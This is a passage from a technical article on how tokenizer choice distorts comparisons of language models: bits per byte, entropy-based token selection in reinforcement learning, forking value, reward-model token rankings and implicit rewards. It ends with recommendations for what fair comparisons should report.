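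$$\frac{30}{60 \ln 2} = 0.72 \text{ bits per character.}$$

Researchers more often use bytes. For a text with $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \text{bits per token}.$$

A character of plain English takes one byte, but a Greek letter takes two and most Chinese characters take three. Bits per byte and bits per character can therefore give different impressions of how well a model handles two languages.

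### What bits per byte leave unsolved

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, test bits per byte on models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With $V$ tokens, encoding each one takes $\log_2 V$ bits. A model whose vocabulary is the 256 single bytes therefore scores 8 bits per byte, while one with 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each scores 16/4 = 4. The second tokenizer halves the score without any model training because its merges already reflect which strings are common.

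Schaeffer and Koyejo found that, on English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers that both have 200,000-token vocabularies differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

They also prove that no metric can have all of these properties:

- For a given tokenizer, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
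- All untrained models get the same score.

The proof considers two untrained models, A and B, that give texts different probabilities because their tokenizers differ. Suppose A's distribution is the true distribution of text. Some model with A's tokenizer can give every text the same probability as B does. A beats this model by the first property, and this model ties with B by the second. So A beats B, which contradicts the third property.

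Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer gives all untrained models the same score, but two models with identical predictions can then get different scores if their tokenizers differ. Which measure to use depends on whether a researcher wants to know how well a model predicts text or how much it has learned during training.

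A lower score in bits per byte is also a poor guide to better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score was only −0.30 for GSM8K and +0.02 for a test of grammar. For multiple-choice questions, they explain the weak relationship by splitting the cost of the correct answer into three terms:

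$$-\log p(y^*) = -\log P(F) - \log P(c^* \mid F) - \log P(y^* \mid c^*).$$

Here $F$ means that the model gives one of the listed options, $c^*$ is the correct option and $y^*$ is the exact text of the answer. Accuracy depends only on the middle term, the choice between options. But across 49 models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first term, which measures whether the model answers in the expected form. The same problem affects methods that use another model's log-probability as a reward. Part of that reward depends on form and wording, and changing the tokenizer can alter that part without changing which answer the model ranks highest.

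### Equal totals with different predictions

Two models can assign the same probability to every complete text but different probabilities to the next letter. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a process that generates only the letters A and B. The vocabulary has the tokens "A", "B" and "AA", and the tokenizer merges two As in a row whenever it can.

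Suppose a text starts with A half the time, and an A is followed by B with a probability of 0.25 and by another A with a probability of 0.75. After an initial A, a byte model gives another A a probability of 0.75. After the token "A", a token model gives it zero, because the tokenizer would have written "AA". The cost in bits of a text that begins with "AB" shows the consequence:

| Model | Cost of "A" | Cost of "B" | Total |
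|---|---|---|---|
| Byte model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Token model | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both models have a boundary after the A, but they divide the log-probability differently. The token "A" also indicates that no second A follows. In English, the token "the" similarly tends to rule out "then" and "there" if those words have their own tokens, while a byte model rules them out only at the space after "the". This limits comparisons over aligned chunks, because one model's score for a chunk may already reflect what comes next.

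Phan and colleagues correct for this by converting the token model's predictions to bytes. They compute the probability that a text begins with certain letters by adding up the probabilities of all canonical token sequences that cover those letters and whose last token starts within them. In the example, the tokens "A" (probability 0.125) and "AA" (0.375) each cover an initial A, so its probability is 0.5. Only "AA" covers two initial As, so the probability that a second A follows the first is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, as in the byte model.

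The conversion requires no training. It improved results by 18% on tasks where the model fills in missing code and the prompt may stop inside a token. It also lets researchers compare or average predictions byte by byte across models with different vocabularies.

### Whether 20% of tokens carry the signal

Percentages of tokens also depend on the tokenizer. In a 100-token response with 20 real decisions, the decisions make up 20% of the tokens. If a finer tokenizer splits the same response into 160 tokens and the 60 additional tokens are all forced, that share falls to 12.5%.

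The best-known percentage of this kind comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which measured the entropy at each of over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition problems. About half the tokens had almost no entropy, and only 20% had more than 0.672. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while low-entropy tokens often completed a word or a mathematical expression.

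Wang and colleagues then trained models on only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.7% accuracy on six sets of math problems, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was half a point. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

The researchers varied the percentage of tokens and the model, but did not vary the tokenizer separately. Llama-3.1-8B, which splits text differently from Qwen3, also did better with 20% of tokens, but its scores were so low that they consider this result less convincing.

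A finer tokenizer would mostly add tokens that complete words. In the example with 160 tokens, the top 20% would be 32 tokens, so training would include all twenty decisions and twelve forced tokens. This might do little harm, since forced tokens have small gradients. A coarser tokenizer could do more harm. If the response had 80 tokens and still contained twenty separate decisions, the rule would keep 16 tokens and miss at least four decisions.

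The segments found with a fixed entropy cutoff, as in Yin and colleagues' method, also depend on the tokenizer. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) found that the entropy at a word's first token is consistently lower than the entropy of the whole word, and that the gap varies by part of speech.

### Evidence from changed vocabularies

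Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, come closest to testing how the unit affects such percentages. They trained a byte model and a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, each with a billion parameters, and compared how the loss was spread over a text. The byte model had more bytes with almost no loss and more with very high loss, and the very high losses were mostly near the boundaries of word-like pieces. Most of the difference between the two distributions disappeared when they averaged the byte model's losses over each stretch of text that the other model treats as a single token.

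Much of the byte model's apparent concentration therefore came from measuring smaller pieces. However, the comparison used loss on existing text and did not test which tokens are useful in reinforcement learning.

In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) added 250 tokens for common reasoning phrases to the vocabularies of existing models and fine-tuned the models to use them, which reduced the number of tokens in their reasoning by 8.1% on average. The new tokens mainly replaced predictable text. In phrases of 16 or more tokens, the entropy after the first token was 79% lower than in text outside such phrases. If all the tokens removed had low entropy, a high-entropy group that made up 20% of the original tokens would make up 21.8% of the tokens in the shortened text, even though the reasoning was the same.

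There seems to be no published comparison that applies the 20% rule to the same model with two tokenizers.

### A total that does not depend on the tokenizer

Entropy also does not measure whether a choice matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of a high-entropy position where the choice is between "company" and "company's", which hardly affects the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning.

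Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, measure the effect on the outcome directly. They define a token's forking value as the variance in the chance of success over the possible next tokens:

$$\nu_t = \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[Q(s_t, y)\big],$$

where $Q(s_t, y)$ is the chance of a correct final answer after choosing token $y$. They prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the chance of success at the start.

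If the model solves a problem half the time, the total is 0.25. Like the telescoping sum of credits, this total would be the same whether the text were split into 100 tokens or 160, provided the model is equally likely to succeed with both tokenizers. A percentage of this total is therefore easier to interpret than a percentage of tokens. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. The 62% and 82% are shares of a fixed total, but the 20% would still change with the tokenizer.

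The training method in *CreditFilter* also depends on the token count. It ranks the tokens of a response from highest to lowest entropy and gives the token at rank $r$ out of $T$ a weight of $2^{-r/(\lambda T)}$, with a minimum for correct responses. With $\lambda = 0.10$, the twentieth most uncertain token has a weight of 0.25 in a 100-token response and 0.42 in a 160-token response.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how quickly uncertainty falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Zhao and colleagues measured the width of this drop as 0.07 to 0.11 for six other Qwen models and 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tokenizers could contribute to this gap, but the model also affects the width. During training, one Qwen model's width for wrong responses rose from about 0.16 to 0.34 with the same tokenizer.

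The kinds of tokens in the top 20% by entropy also vary between models. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) compared models with the same tokenizer on the same texts. Choices about connecting words and formatting accounted for 21% of the high-entropy tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28% for a version trained on more mathematics, and 41% for a reasoning model built from that version. The figure was at most 3% for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, but Papamichalis and Ruane caution that these differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

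### Ranking every token in a vocabulary

Reward models that score whole responses can also rank tokens if each token is treated as a complete answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. The four models built on Google's Gemma each had about 256,000 tokens, and the six built on Llama 3 each had about 128,000.

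The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. The models also distinguished more finely between good answers than between bad ones, overvalued frequent tokens, and gave low scores to words for some minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores may be a side effect of training against harmful content. They conclude that developers should not treat reward models as interchangeable.

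Models built on base models from the same family share a vocabulary, so their rankings can be compared token by token. The same rank isn't equivalent across families because their vocabularies differ in size. Rank 1,000 is in the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary but the top 0.8% of Llama's. Many tokens are also near-duplicates, since both tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. In the ranking from the smallest Gemma model, "love", "Love", "wonder" and "bliss" each appear twice near the top, and the two versions of "love" score 4.34 and 4.31.

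Statistics for a whole vocabulary, such as the spread of its scores, depend on the tokenizer as well as the reward model. Many rare words appear in the ranking only as fragments.

A fairer comparison between families would use the same list of text answers and compare how the models rank them, however many tokens each answer takes. The scores still wouldn't be comparable, because preference training determines only the differences between responses' scores. Christian and colleagues also checked the reward models against a website where people vote on concepts, people and things from Wikipedia.

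### Implicit rewards from different model families

An implicit reward compares a trained model with its own reference model. Both use the same tokenizer, so any advantage the tokenizer gives both models cancels out. But two trained models with identical predictions can have different implicit rewards if their reference models differ.

A single response's implicit reward also isn't comparable between families, because it leaves out the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which differs between models and cancels only in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose two models, with different values of $\beta$, score the same pair of responses:

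| Model | $\beta$ | Log-ratios, preferred and rejected | Implicit rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 12 and 4 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.05 | −6 and −22 | −0.3 and −1.1 | 0.8 |

The models differ in the reward they give each response, but both predict that people would choose the preferred one 69% of the time. Averaging rewards over tokens could hide this preference. If model A's tokenizer splits the preferred response into 60 tokens and the rejected one into 20, both average 0.02 per token.

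Razin and colleagues avoided the problem when they tested implicit rewards in four model families. They counted how often each model ranked pairs of responses correctly, which does not require matching tokens.

Comparing where two models place credit within a response is harder. Researchers can add up the implicit rewards within each word or aligned chunk, but a finer comparison would require dividing those totals arbitrarily among tokens, like the division that Liu and colleagues reject in distillation. Even word totals can shift at the boundaries, as the example with A and B shows. Zhao and colleagues could compare the top 20% of tokens early and late in Se-DPO's training because the tokenizer stayed the same. With two tokenizers, the top 20% might cover different amounts of text, so comparing the same number of words would be better.

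### What a fair comparison should report

Four pieces of information would let readers separate differences between models from differences between tokenizers:

- **Unit:** whether each number applies to a token, byte, word or response, and how many tokens each model uses for the text. "Twenty decisions in 600 characters" is easier to compare than "20% of tokens". *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses whole words when it compares datasets, so that token boundaries cannot affect the result.
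- **Normalization:** what the researchers divided by, and any baseline they subtracted. For bits per byte, the score of an untrained model shows how much of a difference the tokenizer could produce alone. For implicit rewards, readers need $\beta$ and the reference model.
- **Shared boundaries:** how the researchers matched pieces of text, how much text they left out, and whether they converted predictions to bytes. Leaving out unmatched tokens can remove most numbers from a comparison between Qwen and Llama.
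- **Totals over the same text:** each model's sum for the complete response, before any averaging or selection of tokens. If the totals agree and the scores for individual words do not, the models may differ only in where they place the credit.
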